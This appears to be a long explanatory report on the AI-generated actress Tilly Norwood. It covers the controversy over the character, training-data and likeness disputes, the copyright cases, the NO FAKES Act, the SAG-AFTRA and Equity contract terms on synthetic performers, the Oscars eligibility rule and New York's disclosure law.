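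Sophie Maddocks, who researches image-based abuse, gives reasons in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Answers* to think that Jamil was not reading too much into a comic character. Maddocks cites Particle6's description of the character as "always ready to perform" and the joke in "AI Commissioner" about ignoring consent. The joke is weaker evidence than the slogan, since the sketch mocks the executives who tell it.

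### Van der Velden's reply and the comparison with animation

Van der Velden answered her critics on Instagram on Sunday 28 September, two days before SAG-AFTRA's statement, and turned off comments on the post. She wrote that the character was "not a replacement for a human being, but a creative work", and that making it had been "not unlike drawing a character, writing a role or shaping a performance". She called AI "a new paintbrush". Briefly's *Emily Blunt and Sag-Aftra join film industry condemnation of AI actor* quotes her as saying that animation, puppetry and CGI (computer-generated imagery) had "opened fresh possibilities without taking away from live acting". She asked people to judge AI characters as a genre of their own.

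This argument is better than the reaction to it suggested. Most of the complaints about Tilly Norwood apply equally to art forms that nobody wants to abolish. A puppet has no life experience, and an animated character can't refuse a scene or ask for a raise. People still pay to see human actors, and van der Velden told Marie Claire that they will continue to, because humans have "a real affinity to watching other real humans". She expects AI to become a third category beside live action and animation. By her account, the work took 15 people six months.

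Puppetry is the most revealing of her three examples because a puppet has a performer, who chooses each pause and turn of the head. SAG-AFTRA counts puppeteers among its members. Van der Velden does something close to puppetry when she plays the character through performance capture, and SAG-AFTRA partly recognises this in its exception for characters with a live voice.

"AI Commissioner" had no such performer. Hume argues that in work like this the tool "performs the creative act itself", which understates how much the team rejected and revised. But choosing among takes is a director's or an editor's job, and the comparison with puppetry holds only if someone does the performer's job.

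In animation and CGI, a studio pays the animators whose skill brings a drawing to life. If the unions are right about the training data, the performers whose skill went into the generative models were paid nothing. Earlier techniques also took some work from live actors, since digital crowds can stand in for extras. The industry accepted that loss, partly because nobody proposed using the digital extras in leading roles.

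Van der Velden's plea for a separate genre would have been easier to accept if she had made it from the start. In July she had told Broadcast International that she wanted the character to be "the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman". On LinkedIn she wrote that the age of synthetic actors was already here, and that audiences care about the story, "not whether the star has a pulse". Her search for a traditional talent agency also invited comparison with human actors.

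### Forty more characters

Van der Velden kept her plan to build a larger cast despite the backlash. In November she told Deadline that she would create "40 very diverse characters" for Tilly Norwood's universe and "play in this AI genre with a whole new cast". The A.V. Club's *Tilly Norwood creator says she's got 40 more just like "her"* reported that all 40 were in development at various stages, but The Independent reported that only a few were under way and quoted her as saying that "none are ready for release". The Independent's account fits better with her description of the 40 as a plan.

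A varied cast would partly answer Jamil's complaint about starting with a young woman, though the new characters couldn't refuse a scene either. It would also make the idea of a separate genre more credible, since AI characters would play opposite one another, as cartoon characters do. That would be only partly good for actors, because a film cast entirely from Xicoia's characters might need none of them on screen, whereas a film with one synthetic lead still has parts for them.

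## Claims about training data and copied faces

Two accusations about the making of Tilly Norwood are often confused. SAG-AFTRA accuses the companies behind the software of training it on professional performers' work without permission or payment. The Scottish actress Briony Monroe made the narrower complaint that the character looks and moves like her. Either could be true without the other, because a model trained on unlicensed performances need not reproduce anyone's face, and a studio could copy a woman's photograph using software trained only on licensed material.

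### What the models learned from

Particle6's list of outside products for "AI Commissioner" includes Google's Veo 3 and Runway, but it doesn't cover the earlier work on the character's face. Van der Velden's account of prompting ChatGPT suggests that an OpenAI image model was used for the face, but doesn't prove it. Evidence about Veo is therefore relevant to how the character moves and talks, but has little bearing on how it got its features.

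Google has made the most useful disclosure, confirming to CNBC in June 2025 that it trains Veo 3 on part of YouTube's library. YouTube holds trailers, film clips, interviews and many actors' showreels, so that part very likely includes some professional acting. In July 2024, 404 Media published a leaked internal Runway spreadsheet of YouTube channels that the company had apparently collected for training, including Disney's and Netflix's. Runway may have trained its later models on something else.

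Some of the software behind the character's screen performances therefore probably learned partly from professional actors, as Van der Velden has more or less conceded. But nobody outside these companies can say which actors, or how much difference any one of them made. Google may also have had some form of permission, because people who upload videos to YouTube grant it a licence. For a film clip, the uploader is usually a studio or distributor, and the actor may not know about the licence.

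The charge also applies more to some of the character's work than to the rest. In scenes made with performance capture, much of the acting is van der Velden's, but when she types a prompt to make the character cry, the model generates the crying from what it learned about crying faces.

In Broadcast's *Particle 6 wants AI creation Tilly Norwood*, she called training a matter "between the tech companies and the rights holders who are fighting it out", rather than one for the studio to settle. She accepted responsibility for outputs, saying they should not be plagiarised.

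### What the lawsuits show about film footage

A lawsuit against Midjourney, a Californian company that generates images and video, offers the best chance of learning how much film is used to train a video generator. Disney, Universal and other film companies sued it in June 2025, and the court later joined a suit by Warner Bros. to theirs. The studios object both to Midjourney copying their characters in training and to the copies that subscribers receive (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*).

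On 29 September 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved a procedure that both sides had agreed to. Midjourney must copy all the images and video it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The lawyers can look for their clients' films directly instead of guessing from the output. Actors and unions may still learn nothing unless the results appear in public filings. Midjourney also isn't on Particle6's list, so finding Disney films in its training data would be evidence about the industry's habits but not about Tilly Norwood.

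In June 2026, the court denied Midjourney's request for Disney's unsuccessful prompts, the ones that didn't generate material in the complaint. Those prompts would have helped to show how often the model copies a character and how often it makes something new. Midjourney is also trying to narrow the case by citing a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability for customers' infringement. The studios reply that the decision doesn't protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

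Runway, which is on Particle6's list, is also being sued. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports that the car-photography company Evox Productions accuses Runway, Stability AI and DeviantArt of training image generators on at least 100,000 of its pictures. If Evox is right, Runway used copyrighted pictures without permission, but that would not show that it used actors' performances.

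The closest American guidance on whether training itself is legal comes from a case about books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that fair use, which permits some copying without a licence, allowed Anthropic to train its model on books it had legally bought (Wallis, 2025). He didn't extend fair use to the books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the company settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* puts Anthropic's potential liability at trial above $1 trillion. If other judges treat film the same way, a developer's liability could depend more on where it got a film than on whether it trained on it.

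Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the use of Getty's photographs, but dropped its complaint about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court held that the finished model was not an "infringing copy", since it doesn't store the pictures. The judge let Getty appeal on that point. Under this ruling, British actors might have no claim in Britain even if they could prove that an American or Chinese company had trained on their films.

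In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. After strong opposition from the creative industries, the government said in March 2026 that it no longer preferred this option, but it did not choose another. Dropping the plan avoided weakening the position of performers and writers but gave them no new rights.

### Should payment follow the work?

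Sean Astin, SAG-AFTRA's president, argues that AI characters are made from material that doesn't belong to them, and that credit and compensation must follow the work used, according to a paraphrase in *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy* (Pierrepont, 2026). Actors already have a similar arrangement in residuals, which are further payments they receive when a film or programme is shown again, on the theory that someone who keeps profiting from a performance should keep paying for it.

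Van der Velden's best reply compares AI training with how people learn. She told Broadcast that when she employs a director, she doesn't ask whether they have paid to license everything they learned from. The same goes for actors, who all learn by watching other actors without paying, for example, Marlon Brando's estate.

In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about whether training an AI model is like teaching schoolchildren to write. Alsup made the comparison in a case against Anthropic. Vince Chhabria, who was deciding a similar case against Meta, thought it was a bad analogy because teaching children to write doesn't create a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. He still ruled for Meta, since the authors who sued had presented too little evidence that their sales would suffer.

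Chhabria's objection seems right about mechanical learning at this scale, since a director who has watched a thousand films can still make only one at a time. But it applies better to Veo or Seedance than to Tilly Norwood, because a single character can't flood a market. It also leaves open how the money would reach the right people, as a generated scene doesn't come with a list of the performances behind it. A collective licence could get round this, much as music societies collect from bars and radio stations and share out the money by formula, though performers would still get little credit.

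Money from a copyright claim would also often go to someone other than the actors, because the producer usually owns the film. If Disney wins its lawsuit against Midjourney, the actors in Disney's films will not automatically receive a share of the damages.

Particle6 accepts something close to Astin's principle when it can tell whose work is involved. In Webb's *IBC keynote Eline van der Velden on creating AI actor Tilly Norwood*, van der Velden says the studio would need "explicit consent and compensation" to work with a dead performer's estate. She also urges living actors to record their movements and license out digital versions of themselves. The two sides still disagree about actors whose work is only a tiny fraction of the training data.

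### Briony Monroe and Stella Hennen

Monroe has acted mainly in fantasy and horror films, including *The Black Gloves* (2017). In autumn 2025 she said that Tilly Norwood bore a "striking resemblance" to her. She pointed to a medieval-themed promotional picture and mannerisms in the character's showreel. She said she was "terrified" by the secrecy about how the studio had made the character, and that she was consulting Equity.

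Particle6 replied that it had developed the character "entirely from scratch" and had not used Monroe's likeness or personal data. Equity backed Monroe and used her case to argue that the law has gaps. In October 2025 it threatened mass action in which members would demand to know what data AI and production companies held on them.

Stella Hennen, a musician, put her face beside the character's in a TikTok video that went viral the same month. She called the character her "doppelganger", a word that describes a resemblance but not its cause. Neither woman's complaint is publicly known to have led to a lawsuit or a ruling.

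### How much a resemblance proves

The two complaints weaken each other as evidence of copying. Unless someone blended Monroe's and Hennen's faces, the character resembles at least one of them by coincidence, which shows that such a resemblance can occur without copying.

Chance resemblances should happen quite often. The world has roughly 600 million women in their twenties. If only one in a million looked as much like the character as Monroe does, that would be 600 women, and many of them will see a face that appears on news sites everywhere. Van der Velden's prompts also asked for common features, which makes a match more likely.

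Monroe's other points could be stronger evidence, because a similar face, costume and set of gestures would together be harder to explain by chance. But fantasy films share a look, and a generator that has learned it will readily produce a dark-haired young woman in medieval dress. A careful comparison would need to show gestures that distinguish Monroe from other actresses in the genre.

Someone could have copied her by uploading her photograph as a reference, putting her name in a prompt, or fine-tuning a model on her pictures. A model can also reproduce a training picture without anyone intending it, but this is rare. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the training data of the image generator Stable Diffusion, generated 500 pictures for each, and recovered about a hundred of the originals. A working actress's publicity stills are unlikely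 to be among the most-duplicated images on the internet.

Deliberate copying would normally leave traces in the studio's files, such as uploaded pictures and old prompts. The prompts van der Velden described to Brodesser-Akner list features and don't name any actress, which supports her denial, though this is her own account. Particle6 could strengthen its answer considerably by letting an independent examiner see the full record of how the face was made.

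### What the law protects

Most of the relevant laws cover either copying a recording or using a person's identity, and few cover both.

| Law | Who can use it | Training on recordings | A character who looks like someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright, UK and US | Usually the producer or photographer | A possible claim, which US courts are still working out | No claim for the face alone |
| Performers' rights, UK | The performer, unless signed away | A possible claim if the copying happened in the UK | No claim for imitation |
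| Data protection, UK | Any identifiable living person | A right to ask what data a company holds | A way to look for evidence |
| Passing off, UK | Someone with a commercial reputation | No | Only if the public would think the person was involved or approved |
| Right of publicity, many US states | The person, and sometimes heirs | Generally no | Possibly, if the audience recognises the person |

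People in Britain have no general right to control the use of their image. The singer Rihanna won a case against Topshop over a T-shirt with her photograph on it, but only because buyers might have thought she had approved it. Monroe would have to show that viewers similarly believe she approved Tilly Norwood, which is hard for an actress few of them know.

Data protection law is a better tool for finding out what happened. A company must normally answer a person's request for their personal data within a month, but it can be hard to know which company to ask. Particle6 could truthfully answer that it holds nothing on Monroe even if her photographs were in the training data of a company whose software it used.

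In the United States, a right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their identity, but there is no federal version and state laws vary, according to the reference article *No Fakes Act*. Some courts read the right broadly. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the game-show host Vanna White pursue a claim against Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig beside a familiar game board. The robot did not have her face, but viewers knew it represented her. Monroe and Hennen have the opposite problem, because Tilly Norwood's face may be close to theirs but most viewers recognize it as the character's.

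The studio also relies on copyright. Van der Velden told Priestley that the character's images have copyright "because of the human effort" that went into them. Her claim is fairly strong in Britain, where the 1988 copyright act covers computer-generated works even when they have no human author. In the United States, effort doesn't determine copyright, and the Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't make the user an author, however many times the user rewrites them. Editing, arrangement and recorded acting can still qualify for protection, so the strength of the studio's claim there would vary from picture to picture.

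### The NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would give people a federal right they now lack to authorise or refuse digital replicas of their voice and appearance, and to sue over unauthorised ones. SAG-AFTRA's open letter supporting the bill drew more than 16,000 signatures, according to Fuster's *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (2026).

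The bill would probably do little about Tilly Norwood. As introduced, it covers a realistic computer-generated figure only if the figure is "readily identifiable" as a particular individual, and a strong resemblance may not be enough. A studio would also be liable only if it knew it was showing an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoided finding out. After a complaint like Monroe's, a studio would know of the allegation, but not necessarily that it was true. The right does not cover training. The makers of general tools such as Veo would be liable only for products that are designed or marketed mainly to copy specific people, or that have little other commercial use. The Judiciary Committee later replaced the introduced wording, so some of these details may have changed.

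The committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). On 30 September Blackburn, its Republican co-sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz had voted for the bill in committee, but now argued that it might cover satire and the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. The May version exempted satire and parody only when the use was "consistent with the public interest", which leaves much for courts to decide. The Democratic co-sponsor, Chris Coons, called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". If Congress doesn't pass it before the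 session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

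## Union contracts, awards rules and laws on synthetic performers, 2023 to 2026

Copyright and likeness law give actors little control over a character that copies no identifiable person. The most detailed rules on synthetic performers come instead from the union contract SAG-AFTRA won by striking in 2023, two years before Tilly Norwood appeared.

### The 2023 strike and the clause it produced

SAG-AFTRA issued its strike order on 13 July 2023. In *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*, from America's Work Force Union Podcast, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, traced the strike to 40 years of accumulated issues and to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made AI an immediate worry for actors within months. Studios are reluctant to agree to contract language about technology with no record of use, and according to TheWrap, this reluctance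 led to that year's deadlock over AI.

SAG-AFTRA's negotiating committee suspended the strike on 9 November, nearly four months after it began. The union's members ratified the new contract by 78.33% to 21.67%, on a turnout of 38.15%.

The full text is in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the memorandum of agreement with the studios. It defines a synthetic performer as a digitally created asset that meets four conditions:

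- It is meant to give, and does give, the clear impression of a human performer, but not of any identifiable one.
- No human being voices it.
- It is not a digital replica.
- The producer has no employment arrangement for the film with a human performer in that role.

When a producer uses such an asset in a human role, in place of a performer "who would have been engaged under this Agreement", the producer must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any".

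Those last two words weaken the clause a good deal, since the two sides could bargain in good faith and settle on nothing. Under American labour law, bargaining in good faith means making a real effort to agree, but neither side has to give way. In its 2024 bulletin, SAG-AFTRA told members that "consideration" is a legal term with a broader meaning than pay. The bulletin also discussed who would be paid if the union "grants consent", which makes the clause sound stronger than it is, because the contract gives the union no power to withhold consent.

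The union could take a violation to arbitration, a private hearing whose result binds both sides, but it could win only money. An arbitrator couldn't order a studio to recast the part or keep the film off screens.

A separate rule applies when someone types a real actor's name and a facial feature into a generator's prompt. If the result has that actor's recognisable eyes, nose, mouth or ears, the producer needs the actor's consent and must bargain with them directly. If the producer combines features from several actors, this applies to each of them. The rule would probably not have helped Briony Monroe, since the prompts that van der Velden has described contained no names. Its wording also doesn't seem to cover a producer who uploads a photograph without typing a name, although a close enough copy might count as a digital replica.

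On training data, the studios agreed only to meet regularly with the union to discuss payment, again "if any", for using members' past performances to train systems that make synthetic performers.

At first the clause was mostly a precaution. In April 2024 SAG-AFTRA knew of no widespread plan to use synthetic performers, and Google didn't release Veo 3, which Particle6 used for "AI Commissioner", until 18 months after the strike ended.

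### When a person performs the character

Whether Tilly Norwood meets the contract's definition depends on how a studio produces a particular film.

| Method of producing the lead | Synthetic performer under the contract? |
|---|---|
| Software generates the face, body and voice, and nobody has been hired for the role | Yes, if the result passes for human |
| Software generates the face and body, and a person supplies the voice | No |
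| A hired performer supplies the movements through performance capture, and software generates the voice | No, because a human performer has the role |
| Someone with no employment arrangement for the film supplies the movements, and software generates the voice | Possibly |
| The face is recognisable as a real performer's | No, but the rules on digital replicas may apply |

When van der Velden does the acting, the answer could depend on her paperwork, since she might be on the film as a hired performer or only as the head of the company.

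Excluding characters with a human performer makes sense. If a signatory producer hires someone to play Tilly Norwood under the union's terms, that person has a job, a minimum rate and usually residuals, which is most of what the union wants. But the definition has a gap, because a human voice alone would take a character outside the clause even if software generated every frame. A studio might therefore avoid notice and bargaining for a leading role by paying an actor for a few days in a recording booth. The union would presumably fight this, but the wording favours the studio.

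A producer could also argue that Tilly Norwood doesn't give the "clear impression" of a human performer, because Particle6 publicly says the character is AI and viewers who have seen the poster know it. The union would probably answer that the figure on screen looks human regardless of the poster. I expect the union would win, because otherwise a studio could avoid the clause by printing a disclaimer.

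### The Tilly tax

Crabtree-Ireland thought the 2023 contract had too few AI protections. In January 2026, a month before talks on its successor opened, he proposed making synthetic performers as expensive as real ones. The proposal soon became known as the "Tilly tax", which Swezey (2026), in *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters*, described as a fee that would raise a synthetic performer's cost to that of an actor.

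The proposed tax would have required producers to pay into a compensation fund for each role they gave to a synthetic performer. The amount would have matched what they would have paid a SAG-AFTRA member for the same role. No government would have collected the money, so it was not a tax in the ordinary sense. It isn't clear who would have drawn on the fund, or whether any of the money would have reached the performers whose work trained the software.

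Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that hiring an actor for a supporting part would cost $50,000 and generating the part would cost $15,000. Without the tax, the producer would save $35,000 by using software. With the tax, the producer would also pay $50,000 to the fund, bringing the cost of the generated part to $65,000, which is $15,000 more than hiring the actor. Crabtree-Ireland told reporters that if the costs were equal, producers were "going to choose a human every time", The A.V. Club reported.

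That prediction seems too confident. Equal wages would remove only the saving on wages, and a generated character also needs no hotel, make-up or second take, and never falls ill during a shoot. Particle6 claimed the character could cut the cost of a whole production by 90 percent, and most of a film's budget doesn't go to one actor. The tax would also have been hard to calculate for a leading role. Nobody can say exactly what a producer would have paid for the lead in *Misaligned*, because an unknown actress and a star charge very different fees for the same part.

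The tax could have worked better for small parts, because a background actor's fee is easy to look up and the reason to replace one is mostly to save money.

SAG-AFTRA already had a similar rule for advertising. The A.V. Club reported that under the union's commercials contract, anyone who casts a synthetic performer in place of a person must pay 1.5 times the session fee, plus benefit contributions and other costs. When SAG-AFTRA announced the 2025 deal, it gave the 1.5 figure for digital replicas and said only that the terms on synthetic performers removed their economic advantages. Both accounts can be right if the same charge applies to digital replicas and synthetic performers.

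The studios rejected the tax for film and television. Two studio sources told TheWrap that it was a non-starter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios had raised much the same objection in 2023.

### The agreement of May 2026

Talks began on 9 February, broke off on 15 March, resumed on 27 April and ended with a deal on 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The deal did not include the Tilly tax, but the union won a test that producers must pass before using a synthetic performer, and producers who break the rules could face larger damages.

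The best public account of the terms is the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The contract now calls a synthetic performer a "Synthetic", perhaps because the union didn't want to call it a performer. The conditions are much the same as before. Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and state that they don't intend to use a Synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film.

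To pass that test, a producer must show that the Synthetic adds significant value over a digital replica of a real actor, as well as over the actor in person. A studio that wants a character to fall off a building can't justify a Synthetic just by pointing out that the stunt would kill someone, because it could scan an actor, with consent and for pay, and use the replica instead. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction" between replicas and synthetics in what they can do. If he is right, few uses of Synthetics should pass the test.

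The producer must then follow a fixed schedule of notice and bargaining that takes about 26 days, according to the America's Work Force Union Podcast. If the two sides still disagree, the producer can go ahead and risk arbitration. Damages can now exceed the wages a human performer would have earned. The contract summary says they "will not necessarily be limited" to those wages, while the podcast's summary goes further and calls them "potentially unlimited".

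Crabtree-Ireland gave two reasons for not banning synthetic performers: AI companies outside the union's reach would ignore a ban, and studios had a legitimate fear of losing out to those companies. He described the result as a door that had been wide open and was now open only a crack, with a doorstop against it.

The provision's strength depends on the phrase "significant additional value", which nobody has defined. Crabtree-Ireland sees an advantage in this, since a company that can't predict an arbitrator's decision may decide not to take the risk. The uncertainty is also a risk for the union, because one early ruling that a synthetic star's publicity counts as such value could give every later producer a template. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, expected discussions over real projects to help shape firmer terms in the next contract, but this one runs until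 30 June 2030.

I find it hard to say whether the union did better or worse than it would have with the tax. A rich studio could have just paid the tax without giving a reason. Under the new test, a studio has to give a reason, but if the reason is good, it may pay the union nothing.

Under one of the smaller terms, a producer that licenses members' performances to an outside company to train a publicly available generative model must now notify the union and, if asked, discuss payment. This doesn't cover AI companies that take footage without a licence, which is the unions' main complaint. The summary also lists a ban on using an actor's replica during a strike if the actor could refuse the work, but no matching ban for synthetic performers, which don't belong to a union and can't strike.

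Members ratified the deal on 4 June by 91.42% to 8.58%, according to the union's notice, reprinted as *SAG-AFTRA Members ‘Overwhelmingly Approve’ 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Contract Agreement* (2026). Turnout was 19.25%, about half that of 2023, so roughly 18% of eligible members voted for the 2026 contract, compared with 30% for the previous one. Dalton (2026) noted in *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that people widely expected ratification and that a walkout had never seemed likely. Many members may therefore not have bothered to vote, and the low turnout needn't mean that they were unhappy with the contract.

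### Equity's talks in Britain

Particle6 is in London, so an Equity agreement could matter more to it than an American one. Equity spent most of 2026 negotiating new terms with the producers' body Pact. In an indicative ballot in December 2025, which tested members' opinion but did not authorise action, 99% backed industrial action over AI, according to The Canary (2026). That would have meant members refusing to be scanned on set.

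When the American deal passed, Equity's general secretary, Paul Fleming, called it "a clear global minimum standard". Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries* quotes his list of what the standard included, which ranged from scanning and consent to "a commitment to favour human performances". Only that commitment would affect a character that isn't a copy of anyone.

Creamer's *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (17 November 2026) reported that the union had won collective protections in film and television. Equity described them as the first of their kind in the UK, though it had said something similar about an earlier agreement covering programmes for the Welsh-language channel S4C. "Secures" was slightly premature, because nearly 8,000 members still had until 30 November to vote on the offer, which Equity recommended, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact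 Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). EconoTimes describes the offer as protections on digital replicas and higher minimum fees. Such protections would help an actor whom a studio wants to scan, but would do little for an actress who loses a part to Tilly Norwood unless the final agreement also includes the commitment that Fleming wanted.

### Three ways of making *Misaligned*

Particle6 is not publicly known to have signed an agreement with SAG-AFTRA or Equity. Pact, a trade body, once published a profile of the company, which suggests that it was a member, but membership doesn't show that a company has used the union agreement for any particular production. Because the rules that apply depend on who signs which agreement, this section considers the same film under three possible arrangements. Each initially assumes that software generates the lead completely, including the voice.

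If Particle6 makes the film alone and signs nothing, SAG-AFTRA's contract does not apply. The Production Guild's copy of the 2023 agreement shows that the AMPTP negotiated it on behalf of a list of named producers, and it does not bind a London company that is not on such a list and has not signed separately. Particle6 would not have to give the union notice, bargain with it or show that the character adds value. The union could still criticise the film, and its members could refuse to promote it, but the union would have no claim to take to an arbitrator.

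If Particle6 hired a known American actor who belongs to SAG-AFTRA to play opposite Tilly Norwood, that wouldn't by itself bind the studio to the union's contract. But SAG-AFTRA's Global Rule One forbids members to work for producers that haven't signed with the union, even abroad. A member who took the part anyway would risk discipline, so the actor's agent would normally insist that the producer sign with the union for this one film, often through a company set up to make it.

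Using a replica wouldn't avoid the problem. SAG-AFTRA's membership rules also bar members from consenting to the use of their replicas in work the union doesn't cover, according to its summary of the 2025 commercials contract (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

Once the producer has signed, the clause on synthetics could apply to the lead as well as protecting the human actors who appear with it. But the phrase "would have been engaged under this Agreement" leaves room for dispute. If Particle6 had cast a human lead for a film shot in London, it might well have hired a British actress on an Equity contract. The studio could then argue that the character replaced nobody whom SAG-AFTRA's contract would have covered. SAG-AFTRA could answer that the part was open to an American actress too. This would be difficult to settle because no human was cast in the role.

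The union has the most power if a US studio that has signed the contract joins as co-producer. If the contract covers the production, the studio must give notice, show what the character adds, and bargain for about 26 days. It faces a claim for damages if it proceeds without a deal.

The studio would have a decent case, because the heroine of *Misaligned* is herself an AI. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that producers of some films might argue that "the character is itself synthetic", but he didn't promise to accept that argument. Human actors have often played machines, as Alicia Vikander did when she played a humanoid robot in *Ex Machina*, so a synthetic character doesn't require a synthetic performer.

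The 2023 contract exempts non-human characters of the kind that producers have customarily generated without actors, so the studio might try to skip the process by claiming that an AI being isn't a "human role". That exemption fits a dragon or a swarm of insects much better than a character who looks like a young woman, because producers customarily cast young women in such parts.

It would be harder to explain why a replica of a paid actress wouldn't be enough. The best answer is probably that people have heard of Tilly Norwood and the film is built around that character. But if fame is enough to pass the test, the test protects actors only from unknown synthetic performers, and a studio could pass it by promoting a character before casting it.

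If a signatory studio hired an actress to voice Tilly Norwood or play the character through performance capture, the character would not be a synthetic performer under the contract, and the studio would have no duty to bargain over it. The studio would have to give the actress union terms. This is the simplest way for a large studio to join the film, and Particle6 already uses performance capture. A studio that only bought the finished film for distribution would probably have even fewer obligations, since it wouldn't have produced it.

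### The Oscars rule

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, added a rule on AI performers on 1 May 2026, the day before the studios and SAG-AFTRA reached their deal. The Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits eligibility for acting awards to roles that appear in the film's legal billing and are "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". Screenplays must be "human-authored", and the Academy may ask a film's makers how they used generative AI.

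The Academy's rule excludes roles played by AI-generated actors from the acting awards, but it doesn't exclude the films they appear in. *Misaligned* could in principle still compete for its costumes, its music or Best Picture, and a human actor in a supporting part could win an Oscar for a scene with Tilly Norwood. Reports often described the rule as broader than it is. *Most mainstream films already use AI* (Binns and Thomas, 2026) says that films with AI-generated actors are now ineligible, though it adds that the Academy hasn't banned AI altogether.

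A fully generated performance plainly fails the Academy's rule, but it is less clear whether one made with performance capture would. If van der Velden played the lead that way and the film credited her, she could argue that a human had demonstrably performed the role. Any nomination would then go to her rather than to the character. The argument would get harder the more the software changed her acting, because the Academy sets no threshold for how much of a performance must remain.

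The rule can't decide the matter for *Misaligned* yet, because it covers films released in 2026, when *Misaligned* was still in development, and the Academy revises its rules every year. *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (Michigan Public, 2026), an NPR story, reports a statement in which the Academy compared AI to sound, colour and CGI, for which it had also adapted its rules. The rule doesn't stop anyone from making or showing the film. But an Oscar campaign is one reason producers hire respected actors, and a generated lead is now ineligible for an acting award.

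### Disclosure laws

New York has gone further than any other state in regulating synthetic performers, but only in advertising. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's disclosure law on 11 December 2025, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026), and the law took effect on 9 June 2026.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires a business that creates an advertisement for its goods or services to conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer in it, but only if the business actually knows that one is there. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. These amounts are trivial for a large brand, and bad publicity is likely to deter companies more.

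The legal definition is wider than the union's. It covers any asset made or modified with generative AI or another algorithm to give the impression of a performance by a human who can't be identified as a real person, and it has no exception for a character with a human voice or a hired performer behind it. Hiring an actress to voice Tilly Norwood in a perfume advertisement could therefore take the character outside SAG-AFTRA's definition, but the perfume company would still have to tell New Yorkers that the woman on screen was synthetic. The act places this duty on the advertiser and exempts the television stations, newspapers and websites that carry the advertisement.

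A trailer for *Misaligned* would probably need no label. The act exempts an advertisement for a film, television programme or video game if it uses the synthetic performer in a way consistent with its use in the work. A trailer that shows Tilly Norwood in the role it plays in the film meets that condition. The exemption doesn't seem to cover an advertisement for the £18 Tilly hat if the character models the hat and Particle6 aims the advertisement at New York customers.

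The exemption is easy to defend, since film audiences expect invented people, while shoppers may mistake a face in an advertisement for a satisfied customer. But it means New York's law gives cinemagoers no right to know whether a person played the lead. Other states may copy the law. After it took effect, ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* reported that similar legislation was pending in California, where SAG-AFTRA and most of the big studios are based.

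## The music video and test scenes, January to June 2026

On 10 March 2026, Particle6 released "Take the Lead", a four-minute music video in which Tilly Norwood tells actors to embrace AI. It came out in the week of the Oscars, a month into SAG-AFTRA's talks with the studios and five days before the talks broke off. Van der Velden played Norwood through performance capture, both in the video and in a set of dramatic scenes that Particle6 has not released.

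### "Take the Lead"

The song came from an essay that van der Velden wrote for Variety in 2025. She argued that a real person and a human vision were behind the character, and urged actors not to get "locked out of the future". SAG-AFTRA replied that the human effort was real but "insults the artistry of our performers". According to Brodesser-Akner, van der Velden then fed the essay into ChatGPT to generate a song. Particle6's press release, *AI Superstar Tilly Norwood Drops Debut Musical Comedy Video* (2026), credits Suno, a service that generates whole songs, including the singing. ChatGPT probably drafted the lyrics, and Suno produced the music and the voice.

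Many of the lyrics reply to critics. The character calls itself "just a tool, but I've got life" and, in a line quoted by WOKV, sings "I'm not a puppet, I'm the star." That claim is odd because the character's movements came from van der Velden, who had compared AI characters to puppetry six months earlier. The lines the press quoted don't mention paying the performers whose work trained the software. The closest is "I didn't come from nowhere", which the unions could quote to support their own case.

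In the video, the character performs in a stadium, sits on Graham Norton's couch, swings on a wrecking ball like Miley Cyrus and rides an inflatable flamingo through the clouds. The video opens with the words "The following production was made by 18 real humans", according to Creativepool's *Particle6 London*. The published credits include a director, a costume designer, a comedy writer, a "creative prompter" and one actor, van der Velden, but no composer, musician or singer. The song, which is about human creativity, appears to have had no human musicians, though the list may be incomplete.

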